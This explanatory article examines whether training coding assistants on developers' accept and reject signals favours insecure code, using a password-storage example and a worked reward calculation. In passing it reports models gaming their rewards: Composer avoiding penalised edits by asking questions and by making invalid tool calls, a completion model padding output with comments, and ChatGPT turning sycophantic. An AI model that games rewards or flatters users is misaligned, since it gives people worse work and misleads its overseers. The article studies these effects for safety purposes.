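# Why developers accept insecure AI code, and whether training on their feedback makes assistants less safe

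## How a developer's choice can become training data

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to write or edit source code for a developer. Some finish the line the developer is typing, some take instructions in conversation, and some carry out whole tasks from a command line. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor among the commercial products.

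Assistants sometimes write insecure code, which is code with vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use). Developers often accept this code along with the rest. Some companies now train their models on records of what developers accept, so a habit of accepting insecure code could shape the next version of the model.

### One function, two versions

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a function that registers new users on a website. The function has to store each user's name and password so that the site can check the password at the next login. The assistant could write a short version that saves the password in plain text, or a longer one that hashes the password and saves only the hash.

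IBM's *How not to store passwords* explains that hashing is a one-way calculation that always gives the same result for the same input. One-way means that nobody can run it backwards to get the password from the hash, whereas anyone with the key can reverse encryption. Because the same password always gives the same hash, the site can check a login by hashing what the user types and comparing the result with the stored hash.

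With hashing alone, two users with the same password get the same hash, so an attacker who steals the database can hash a long list of common passwords once and look for matches across every account. A salt is a random value, normally different for each account, that the site combines with the password before hashing and stores beside the result. It forces the attacker to repeat the guessing for each account. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, requires both hashing and a salt of at least 32 bits. It also calls for a cost factor, a setting that makes each hash slower to calculate. The delay hardly affects a login, which needs one calculation, but it greatly slows an attacker, who may need billions.

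The developer then tests the function. An ordinary functional test registers a user, then checks that the right password works and a wrong one fails. Both versions pass because they differ only in what they store in the database, which this test doesn't check.

Finding the flaw takes a security check. One option is a static analyser, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw without running it. It can flag the plain-text version if someone has given it a rule for that pattern. Another option is to attack the running program. *BaxBench* (2025) is a set of 392 tasks in which models write the server side of web applications. It runs functional tests on each application, separately runs attacks on it, and then searches the files on the machine for passwords and unencrypted secrets.

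A developer who skips such checks may not learn of the problem for years. Plain-text storage does no damage until an unauthorized person reads the database, and then most of the damage falls on the site's users. Many people reuse passwords, and Security Boulevard (2018), a trade publication, noted that attackers can easily use stolen credentials on other sites. The delay can be long even at a company with large security teams. In September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €91 million over social media passwords it had inadvertently stored in plain text. Meta had notified the regulator in March 2019. No outside party obtained the passwords, but the commission stressed that anyone who misused them would have had access to users' accounts.

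### What accepting means

Acceptance means adding a suggestion to the code. How much thought a developer gives this depends a good deal on the tool.

Inline suggestions appear as dimmed text at the cursor while the developer types. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the developer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or Escape to dismiss it, and can also accept only the next word or line. If the registration function is suggested this way, the developer may take about a second to decide. The acceptance rate, a common measure of such tools, is the share of shown suggestions that developers accept.

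In chat, the developer says what to change. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Copilot Chat view features* describes a mode in which Copilot applies its changes directly in the editor, sometimes across several files, and highlights them. The developer can then choose Keep or Undo for the whole set. One click on Keep could accept the registration function along with a sign-up form, a database table and some page layout, so a developer who mainly cared about the form would also accept the way the function stores passwords.

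When a coding agent edits files and runs commands by itself over many steps, it is hard to say when the developer accepts a change. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the agent's edits are saved to disk before the developer reviews them, so the application already runs with the new code. Choosing Keep only clears the "pending" mark. Staging the files, the usual step before recording a change in version control, also counts as keeping them, and in one older type of session a setting can keep all edits automatically after a delay.

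Recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally start interactive sessions in an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer. That reviewer blocks actions that exceed the request, use unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow hostile instructions. A function that stores passwords in plain text inside the developer's own project fits none of those descriptions, so it could enter the code without any person deciding whether to accept it. A record that the developer "kept" the function would then mean only that nobody objected.

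### From a reaction to a reward

Preference-based training adjusts a model so that it produces more of what people choose or approve. The cycle has four steps:

1. The model produces outputs and people see them.
2. People react, by choosing one output over another, pressing a key or clicking a thumb.
3. Software converts the reactions into a reward, a number for each output.
4. A training algorithm changes the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely and outputs with low rewards become less likely.

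The people in the second step were at first mostly paid raters. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, who ranked outputs from OpenAI's models. Training needs far more judgements than 40 people can supply, so the team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Its predictions then served as the reward. Raters preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own raters and researchers.

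Ordinary users judge code under different conditions from paid raters. A company can tell raters to count a password stored in plain text as a failure, show them two versions of the code side by side, and give them time to read both. A developer at work usually sees one version and has a deadline, and nobody records the reasons for their reaction.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built a reward model from such users' feedback, using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team raised the share of hearted replies to 10% in a training set of a million examples and labelled every other reply as negative. Training against the resulting reward model increased hearts by up to 28% in a live test. But the reward model also tended to give refusals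 lower scores, including correct ones, because people seldom heart a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied instead on a separate safety reward built from expert judgements. These users were chatting rather than programming, so the size of the effect may not carry over to coding assistants, but the cause could, since a developer may have just as little reason to reward a precaution.

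Coding tools can calculate a reward directly from how developers respond to suggestions, without using a reward model. Cursor's inline suggestion system, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the developer accepts, −0.25 for one that the developer rejects, and 0 when the system shows nothing. Cursor deploys an updated model, collects users' responses and is ready for the next training step within two hours. RLinf's guide to building a similar loop, *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, describes a plug-in that records even less. It reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user edits something else.

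Under Cursor's simplified reward, the plain-text and hashed functions each earn 0.75 if the developer accepts them. Security can affect the average reward only by changing how often developers accept suggestions.

### Three possible answers

Training on developers' feedback can make an assistant's code more secure, make it less secure, or leave its security unchanged, depending on the pattern in the rewards.

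Feedback may favour security, in which case developers would accept the hashed version more often than the plain-text one, or undo it less, and training would make hashing more common. GitHub appears to expect something like this. Since 24 April 2026 it has trained on data from individual Copilot subscribers unless they opt out, including the outputs they accept or modify and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It told subscribers that taking part would help its models suggest "more accurate and secure" code patterns. In the announcement, GitHub cited higher acceptance rates as evidence that earlier training on Microsoft employees' data had worked, but it gave no security measurements.

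Feedback may also select against security. The hashed version is longer, may need an extra library and takes more effort to read. If developers reject it more often for these reasons, secure outputs earn less reward than insecure ones and training makes them rarer, even if no developer wants insecure code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related failure outside programming. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became markedly more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It had changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings, but the company concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

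The remaining possibility is that developers accept both versions at nearly the same rate, so both earn nearly the same reward. This weak signal is mostly harmless on its own, but it would not correct a model that starts out writing code with plain-text storage. If some other part of training happened to reward shorter code, developers' feedback would do little to counteract it.

A company deciding whether to train on feedback needs to know whether that feedback selects against security or is only a weak signal of it. If it selects against security, more feedback makes the model less secure, and any security training has to overcome that effect. If the signal is weak, the company has to get its information about security elsewhere, but the feedback doesn't work against security training. The answer could easily differ between kinds of flaw, since some are much easier to see than others.

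This matters for what one can call trainable safety, meaning safe behaviour that a model can learn in training and keep after later training on user feedback. A company can probably teach a model to hash passwords by showing it enough good examples, but the model may stop doing so after months of training on which suggestions developers accept by pressing Tab.

### Generated code and shipped code

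People often confuse the claim that models generate insecure code with the claim that developers ship more of it because they use models. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026) points out that the second claim is about a person and a model working together, not just the model's output. People edit and reject suggestions, so testing the second claim requires real programmers and a comparison group without an assistant.

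The first claim is well supported. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, describes assistants as writing plausible code with incomplete security unless told otherwise, though how often they do this varies with the model and the task.

Evidence on the second claim is mixed. In *Lost at C*, a 2023 experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, 58 student programmers wrote a shopping list program in C, a language in which small mistakes with memory can become serious vulnerabilities. The half who had an assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the rest. Sandoval warns that programmers introduce so many bugs in C, with or without help, that a difference could be hard to detect, and that a web application might give a different result. But an earlier experiment, which *From Preventive to Reactive* cites, found that participants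 with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

Developers also write insecure code without an assistant. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks both with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them produce working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution in either condition, even though the researchers had told them that security would be evaluated. Telling participants this affects how the result should be interpreted, and some researchers have deliberately varied it. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) summarises one such experiment, in which 20 students worked on password storage.

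None of these comparisons measures what a training system would have learned from the same sessions. If the developer presses Tab on the plain-text function, notices the problem an hour later and rewrites it with a salted hash, a study of shipped code would count no vulnerability. But a system that records only the Tab press would still give the plain-text version its full 0.75. The rewrite can correct that reward only if the company also tracks what happens to code after the developer accepts it. Cursor has begun tracking this for its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports how often the agent's edits persist in the code and how often users send a dissatisfied reply.

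## Finding out which developer reactions train the model

A company has to list the developer reactions its product records and trace how each is used before it can tell whether a developer's later rewrite of a suggestion can correct the reward from the Tab press that accepted it. A reaction may become part of a reward or mark code as an example for the model to imitate. It may also train a filter that controls which suggestions appear, or help the company choose which of several trained models to release. Any of these uses can change how often developers see secure code, so a list that covers only the reward is incomplete.

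For each reaction, the list should give the event that triggers it, how long the product waits for that event, and which users it leaves out. It should also note any data the company discards before training, because a model can learn to exploit the gap this leaves.

### What the early Copilot logs contained

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied two weeks of GitHub Copilot logs from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft. They saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted 33,523, or 19.9%, although the paper gives the acceptance rate as 21.4%.

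Each log entry held the time, the action, the suggestion and the prompt, which is the part of the programmer's code that Copilot sent to the model. If the programmer kept typing, Copilot logged a rejection, so it would record the same action for someone who noticed that a suggested function stored passwords in plain text and someone who never looked at it. But because the log kept the text of each suggestion, a company with similar records could run a static analyser on the suggestions and compare how often developers accepted flagged and unflagged code.

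The team wanted to use the logs to hide suggestions that cost programmers more time than they save. A programmer has to wait for a suggestion and check it. If they accept it, they edit it instead of writing the code themselves. Under the paper's assumptions, a suggestion saves time only if its chance of acceptance is above a threshold:

threshold = (checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time − editing time)

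Suppose checking takes 4 seconds, waiting 1, writing 30 and editing 10. The threshold is then (4 + 1) ÷ (30 − 10), or 25%. The formula counts only the programmer's own time, so it leaves out the damage from a breach two years later. It also leaves out the benefit of a precaution the programmer would have skipped. Someone who would have stored the password in plain text saves no writing time when Copilot supplies the hashing code, but still has to check it.

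The team could not predict checking times well, so they built a filter based only on the chance of acceptance. Before Copilot generates anything, a first model estimates that chance from the code and the programmer's recent actions. If the programmer has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row, for instance, the filter can show nothing. When the first model is too uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model makes a new estimate that also uses the suggestion's text. In past sessions, the filter could have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. For 12.9% of suggestions, Copilot would not have needed to generate any text. Such a filter raises the acceptance rate even though the suggestions themselves are no better. GitHub later built a minimal version of it into Copilot.

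Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time. In a separate sample, 21 programmers reviewed 1,096 suggestions and labelled their state of mind at each one, choosing from twelve states. Adding these labels to a model raised its accuracy at predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. The programmers already knew whether they had accepted each suggestion when they chose the labels, so hindsight may explain some of the gain. Still, the result suggests that the same function can receive a different reward depending on whether the developer is checking it or thinking about something else. With enough data, lapses of attention average out unless developers pay least attention to particular kinds of code, such as routine login forms.

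Mozannar and colleagues then tested what would happen if Copilot chose between suggestions by their predicted acceptance. They trained a model to predict acceptance from the prompt and the suggestion. They cut off the correct solutions to 164 Python problems at every possible point and looked for the piece of each solution that the model rated highest, which ideally would be the complete solution. When the prompt held only a description of the function, the top-rated piece could be almost any length. When the prompt also included at least one line of the solution, the top-rated piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token (a word or part of a word).

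This is probably because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion. The team cautioned that Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, in which case the model could have learned the bias from its training data. A preference for fragments would make acceptance even less informative about security, because the first line of the registration function may well be the same whether or not the function later hashes the password.

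GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from October 2025, describes the same bias in Copilot. The company had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to also measure how many suggested characters developers accepted and kept. Its new model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early attempt at reinforcement learning (training by reward) had the opposite fault, because the model padded its completions with comments until GitHub added a penalty. The rewards covered quality, relevance and helpfulness, but GitHub did not name security among them. They did favour modern programming interfaces, which may steer the model away from some outdated cryptographic functions.

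### Cursor Tab

The Copilot filter left the language model unchanged, whereas Cursor's loop for Tab retrains the model that writes the suggestions. In September 2025, Cursor announced a new version of Tab trained this way.

The loop uses a policy gradient algorithm, a common kind of reinforcement learning. Its calculation is only valid for reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. Steps are at most two hours apart, so the loop can use a Tab press but not a colleague's code review the next day.

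The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so developers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). On those figures, much of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that developers would have rejected. That makes the product less distracting, but it is weak evidence that the accepted code got better, let alone more secure.

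Tab's production reward also accounts for two things that the simplified version published by Jackson and colleagues leaves out: the size of a suggestion and whether Tab could jump to another part of the code to suggest more. Size matters because the amount of code developers accept can change a lot while the acceptance rate stays the same. Windsurf, which makes a competing editor, reported that version 2 of its own Tab feature produced 54% more characters per prediction at a constant acceptance rate. A developer who pressed Tab just as often would then have about 50% more code to check.

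### Composer and the questions that avoided edits

In 2026, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. (*SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reported that SpaceX now owns Cursor and has renamed the product.) Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to simulate, so Cursor also trains Composer on the responses of real users.

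Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then tests for serious regressions and releases the new version if the results are good. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. Latency also fell by 10.3%, so users may have been responding partly to the extra speed.

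Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. A bad edit could lower the reward, but a clarifying question could not, because it left no code to penalise. Composer therefore learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wanted some questions, since developers' instructions can be ambiguous and an agent that edits too eagerly causes problems. But because of a quirk in the reward function, asking never became the worse option, however often Composer asked instead of editing.

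To illustrate how this can happen, suppose a successful edit earns a reward of 1, a failed edit loses 2, and a question earns 0. An edit with a 60% chance of success then averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, or −0.2, so the model does better by asking. If asking is never penalised, the same is true of every similar task, even when the developer has already given clear instructions. Jackson and colleagues reported that, left unchecked, Composer's editing rate would have dropped steeply. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but did not publish the details of the quirk or the correction.

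So training on feedback can make an assistant too cautious as well as too careless. The caution in this case had little to do with security, though. An edit counted as risky if it was likely to earn a bad reward, whether or not it was likely to harm the developer's users. If developers keep functions that store passwords in plain text, writing one would count as safe, and Composer would have had no incentive to ask about it.

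Another failure came from data that Cursor threw away. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded every example in which the call was invalid. Because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The same could happen with security. For example, if a company dropped every session in which a security scan blocked the code, the model would learn nothing from those blocks.

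User feedback also works alongside rewards from simulated tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewarding code for correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. The hashed registration function is longer, so the succinctness reward could count against it, depending on how Cursor judges succinctness. The engineering principles could count in its favour, but the report does not define them. Cursor also penalises the agent for the effort it spends, including reasoning and tool calls, and the penalty for each extra step is larger on easy tasks than on long ones. A registration function is an easy task, so an unrequested security check would add a relatively large penalty. Cursor also tests how the model handles ambiguous prompts and whether it edits code when it should only answer a question. The report's list of such evaluations includes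 code quality but not security.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training the next version on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it. The original tests determine the reward, so if they only check that users can log in, code storing passwords in plain text would receive the full reward here too.

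### GitHub's next edit suggestions

Copilot's next edit suggestions feature predicts which existing code a developer will change next, and how. GitHub, by contrast, used developers' reactions to help choose which version of this model to release, but not as the reward for training it.

GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, the proposed changes that developers submit for review before merging them into a project. The resulting model was too cautious. It tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and performed worse than a general language model without the extra training. GitHub concluded that pull requests show only the finished edit and omit the order in which developers made changes, the attempts they abandoned, and nearly all the moments when the right action was to leave the code alone. It replaced this data with recordings of editing sessions by internal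 volunteers, and found that a smaller, carefully chosen set worked better than a larger one.

GitHub then added reinforcement learning with a grader, a large reasoning model that scores each suggestion against written criteria, including correctness and how easy the change is to read on screen. GitHub did not mention a security criterion, although a grader could apply one without help from users.

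GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and, at the last stage, gives the most promising ones to a small share of users. Before deciding what to release, it tracks how often those users accept or hide suggestions and how quickly suggestions appear. Over the summer of 2025 it tested nearly thirty candidates and released none, because none was strong enough to replace the model from May. The table below shows how the models it did release changed users' behaviour. The last column multiplies the first two changes, treating both as relative.

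| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

As with Tab, the later gains in acceptance rate came with fewer suggestions, and developers accepted no more in total. Choosing between models in this way can also affect security without training on users' reactions. If users accept more from the candidate that writes insecure code more often, GitHub's test would favour releasing it. The company would have to measure each candidate's security separately to detect this.

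### Whose reactions count

GitHub's policy has changed since it built that feature. Under the earlier rule, described in Microsoft's *Manage GitHub Copilot policies, features, and extensions for individuals*, GitHub did not train on individual users' prompts, suggestions or code, and users could not turn such training on. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) replaced that rule with the current opt-out policy for the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, but preserved the choice of users who had already opted out of data collection. By November, the policy also covered the newer Max plan, according to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*.

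Besides the accepted outputs and ratings, the data can include the surrounding code, comments, file names and how a developer moves around a project. Some of this could help with security. If a developer accepts the registration function and then reopens the file to add a salt, the navigation and the modified output together contain the correction. GitHub would still have to connect the edit to the earlier acceptance and treat it as evidence against the original suggestion.

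The policy excludes Business and Enterprise customers. Large organisations are more likely than individuals to have security reviewers and compulsory scans, so excluding them may remove many of the reactions informed by such checks. Cursor can't train on the code of users who turn on its Privacy Mode. A forum thread, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, quotes Cursor's security page as saying that more than half of all users have it on. For everyone else, ConductAtlas, which keeps records of company policies, lists prompts, editor actions and code snippets among the data Cursor may use for training. If people who turn on Privacy Mode also care more about security, the remaining feedback would understate how much developers as a whole value security. Neither company has published a comparison that would show whether these exclusions skew the feedback.

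### How the signals compare

A hidden flaw can affect a signal only if someone discovers it before the company records the reaction. The table compares five signals on that basis. The merge times are typical of ordinary software work and vary widely between teams.

| Signal | When it usually arrives | How a hidden flaw could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | Within seconds | The developer notices the flaw while reading |
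| Persistence of an edit | Within about an hour for Composer, or later if the company keeps tracking the code | Someone finds the flaw and rewrites the code in that time |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | Within about an hour for Composer | The flaw causes visible trouble, or the developer checks for it and complains |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Often soon after the response, if at all | The developer knows about the flaw when rating |
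| Merging into the project | Hours to days later | A reviewer or static analyser finds the flaw and blocks the change |

Persistence is a better signal than acceptance because it can show that a developer later changed their mind. But it also rewards code that nobody looks at again. A function that stores passwords in plain text works from the first day, so a developer has no practical reason to reopen it. A version that hashes them might need a rewrite because of a missing library, and that rewrite would count against the secure code.

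Complaints let a developer explain the problem in words, and ratings let them judge the whole response. But people mostly complain about what they can see, such as a slow login or an unfamiliar dependency, and they can't see a missing salt. Ratings may also be scarce, as hearts were for the Meta AI chatbot.

Merging probably carries the most information about security, provided that the team really reviews its code and runs a scanner. But it is slow and applies to a whole set of changes, so a blocked merge may not show which suggestion caused the problem. GitHub also found that pull request data, which comes from the end of the process, was poor training data for the edits in between. A company could still use merging as a reward if it trained the model's editing habits on live sessions and treated the review result as a separate signal about the finished code.

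Waiting longer would help with all of these, but the pace of training limits how long a company can wait. If Cursor ran its five-hour cycle without a break, it would produce about 1,750 versions of Composer in a year. A flaw found after a year would be in code from a model that Cursor had replaced many times, and the policy gradient method works best on reactions to the current model. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. The user could still approve a complete result that stores passwords in plain text.

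### What the companies have not disclosed

Cursor and GitHub have published enough to show that developers' reactions matter, but not enough for an outsider to list every reaction that trains either company's models. In its accounts of training Tab and Composer, Cursor does not give the full reward formula for either or specify how long an edit must survive to count as persistent. When GitHub announced its new policy, it listed the reactions it may use but did not explain whether an accepted suggestion becomes an example to imitate, part of a reward, or only a statistic for comparing models.

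In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using the two companies' "combined data". It did not say whether this data includes users' reactions.

For other assistants, general privacy settings give only part of the answer. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. A conversation with a coding agent can contain accepted edits, failed tests and complaints, but permission to train on it does not show which of these, if any, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google turns into a reward. A customer who needs to know has to ask the company.

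## Calculating whether feedback favours secure or insecure code

Cursor's simplified reward for Tab is enough to calculate when developers' feedback would favour insecure code. The example is again the choice between the plain-text and hashed registration functions. The model below is deliberately simple, and its inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any product.

### The condition

With 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 for showing nothing, a suggestion whose chance of acceptance is p earns an average reward of:

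0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Jackson and colleagues chose these numbers so that showing a suggestion has a positive average reward only when p is above 25%. A company that preferred a cut-off of 15% could use 0.85 and −0.15, which would make the average reward p − 0.15. With either cut-off, two suggestions differ in average reward by exactly as much as they differ in their chance of acceptance.

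Four quantities determine those chances for the registration function:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Chance of accepting the insecure version when its flaw goes unnoticed | 0.34 |
| c | Acceptance lost to the secure version's friction, such as extra code to read | 0.04 |
| d | Share of cases in which the developer notices the flaw | 0.05 |
| g | Acceptance lost when the developer notices the flaw | 0.20 |

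Developers accept the secure version with chance a − c. They accept the insecure version with chance a when they miss the flaw and a − g when they notice it, which averages out at a − d × g. The secure version therefore earns more only if:

d × g > c

With the example values, d × g is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which is below the 0.04 lost to friction. Acceptance is 0.34 − 0.04 = 0.30 for the secure version and 0.34 − 0.01 = 0.33 for the insecure one. Their average rewards are 0.05 and 0.08, so this feedback favours the insecure version.

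Rates around 30% are realistic for inline suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) gives about 30% for the cloud-based completion in JetBrains' code editors and 27.5% for GitHub Copilot in 2022. The values of c, d and g are guesses.

None of the developers in this example wants insecure code. When they notice the flaw, they accept the plain-text version only 14% of the time, less than half as often as the hashed one. But they notice it in one case out of twenty, whereas the hashed version is always longer, which puts some developers off.

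The cut-off matters when the model can also show nothing. Suppose the request is harder to satisfy, so a is 0.28 instead of 0.34. The secure version's chance of acceptance is then 0.24, so showing it earns −0.01 on average, while showing the insecure version still earns 0.02. Training would favour showing the insecure version most, then showing nothing, then showing the secure version.

A gap of three percentage points is also hard to detect in a small study. Researchers would need about 3,800 independent decisions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Tab's training can draw on far more decisions, so it could respond to a difference that an experiment with a few dozen developers would miss.

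### How far training moves the model

The condition gives the direction of the change. Its size depends on how strongly training pursues the reward. Preference-based training often includes a penalty for leaving the starting model, which keeps the model from giving up useful behaviour for a little more reward. Training then maximises:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each output. A small β means a weak penalty.

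*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the best model that training could produce. Its probability for each output is the starting probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity that training maximises depends only on how far the trained model is from this reweighted one, so it is highest when the two match exactly. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that the reweighted model has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

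For two outputs to the same request, the rescaling cancels:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference ÷ β)

The reward difference is 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03. If the model starts by writing each version half the time, the odds of secure code are 1. With β = 0.1, the odds fall to exp(−0.3), or about 0.74, so the model writes secure code about 43% of the time (0.74 ÷ 1.74). With β = 0.02, they fall to exp(−1.5), or about 0.22, and the share of secure code is about 18%.

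| β | Odds multiplied by | Secure share, starting from 50% | Secure share, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 43% | 98.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 18% | 95.7% |

If a model already hashes passwords almost every time, training on the feedback lowers that rate by only a few percentage points. At β = 0.02, its insecure share rises from 1% to 4.3%, which would still add many vulnerabilities in a widely used product.

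Both values of β have precedents. Ouyang and colleagues got their best human ratings with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02, and Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. But those teams were not using acceptance as the reward, and the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that values of β are not directly comparable between two common training algorithms. The 43% and 18% therefore show how sensitive the outcome is to β and are not forecasts.

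Jackson and colleagues do not mention such a penalty in their account of Tab. Without one, the model that earned the highest reward would write only the insecure version, though a real training run may stop long before that. Frequent retraining can also weaken a penalty if each round measures distance only from the previous round's model. The multipliers then compound, so five full rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one at β = 0.02.

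Some experimental evidence supports using average rewards to predict the direction of the shift. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Because they selected among finished answers instead of retraining the model, the experiment tests the direction of the shift but not its size.

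Shapira and colleagues also show that when training optimises strongly for reward, a few outputs with very high rewards can matter more than their group's average. Suppose there are two equally common ways to write the secure function, and developers accept one 40% of the time and the other 20%. The average is still 30%, below the insecure version's 33%, but at β = 0.02 training concentrates on the more popular secure version, and the secure share rises from 50% to about 94%. The condition d × g > c is exact only if all secure versions are about equally acceptable to developers, and likewise all insecure ones. A company that finds even one secure version that developers readily accept may therefore end up with a much larger share of secure code than its averages suggest.

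### Three changes that reverse the result

Keeping the other example values fixed, the secure version comes out ahead if any one of these changes is large enough:

- **Developers notice more flaws.** The share d has to exceed c ÷ g, or 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.20. They would have to notice the flaw in more than one case in five, four times as often as in the example. Experiments on whether developers can tell secure code from insecure code provide evidence on d.
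- **Secure code causes less friction.** The loss c has to fall below d × g, or 0.01, a quarter of its example value. Studies of warnings and secure defaults provide evidence on c.
- **The company adds a security bonus.** A separate reward for secure code has to exceed 0.03, the gap between the two average rewards.

Stronger reactions from the developers who notice the flaw would not be enough. Even if they always rejected the insecure version, g could be no larger than a, which is 0.34, so d × g would be at most 0.017, still less than 0.04.

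Smaller changes in detection and friction can combine. If developers notice the flaw in 10% of cases and friction lowers the secure version's score by 0.02, the two versions score the same, so any further rise in detection or fall in friction favours the secure one. Friction can also be negative, for example if a framework offers a single call that hashes the password, making the secure version shorter. The secure version would then score higher even if nobody noticed the flaw in the other.

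A bonus for secure code does not depend on developers' behaviour, but the company needs some way to recognise secure code. A bonus of exactly 0.03 only stops the secure version's share from falling. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, and the same formula gives 0.03 here. With a bonus of 0.05, the secure version's reward is 0.02 higher than the insecure version's, and its share rises from 50% to 55% at β = 0.1 or 73% at β = 0.02. Extra rewards of this kind are ordinary practice. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes separate rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

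Details of the reward unrelated to security can matter as much. If Tab's unpublished adjustment for size made the whole reward proportional to length, a secure version 1.6 times as long as the insecure one would earn the same reward, because 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.08.

### When the rewards are equal

If friction reduces acceptance exactly as much as noticed flaws do, the reward difference is zero and the odds in the formula don't change. The same is true if developers never notice the flaw and don't mind the extra code.

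In practice, the share of secure code may still change. The formula assumes that training can adjust the probability of each output separately, but a real model learns general patterns from a limited number of examples. Features that usually go with acceptance can therefore influence its output even where they don't affect acceptance. For example, if developers reject long suggestions in other kinds of code, the model may learn to write less everywhere, making it less likely to produce the hashed function, which is longer.

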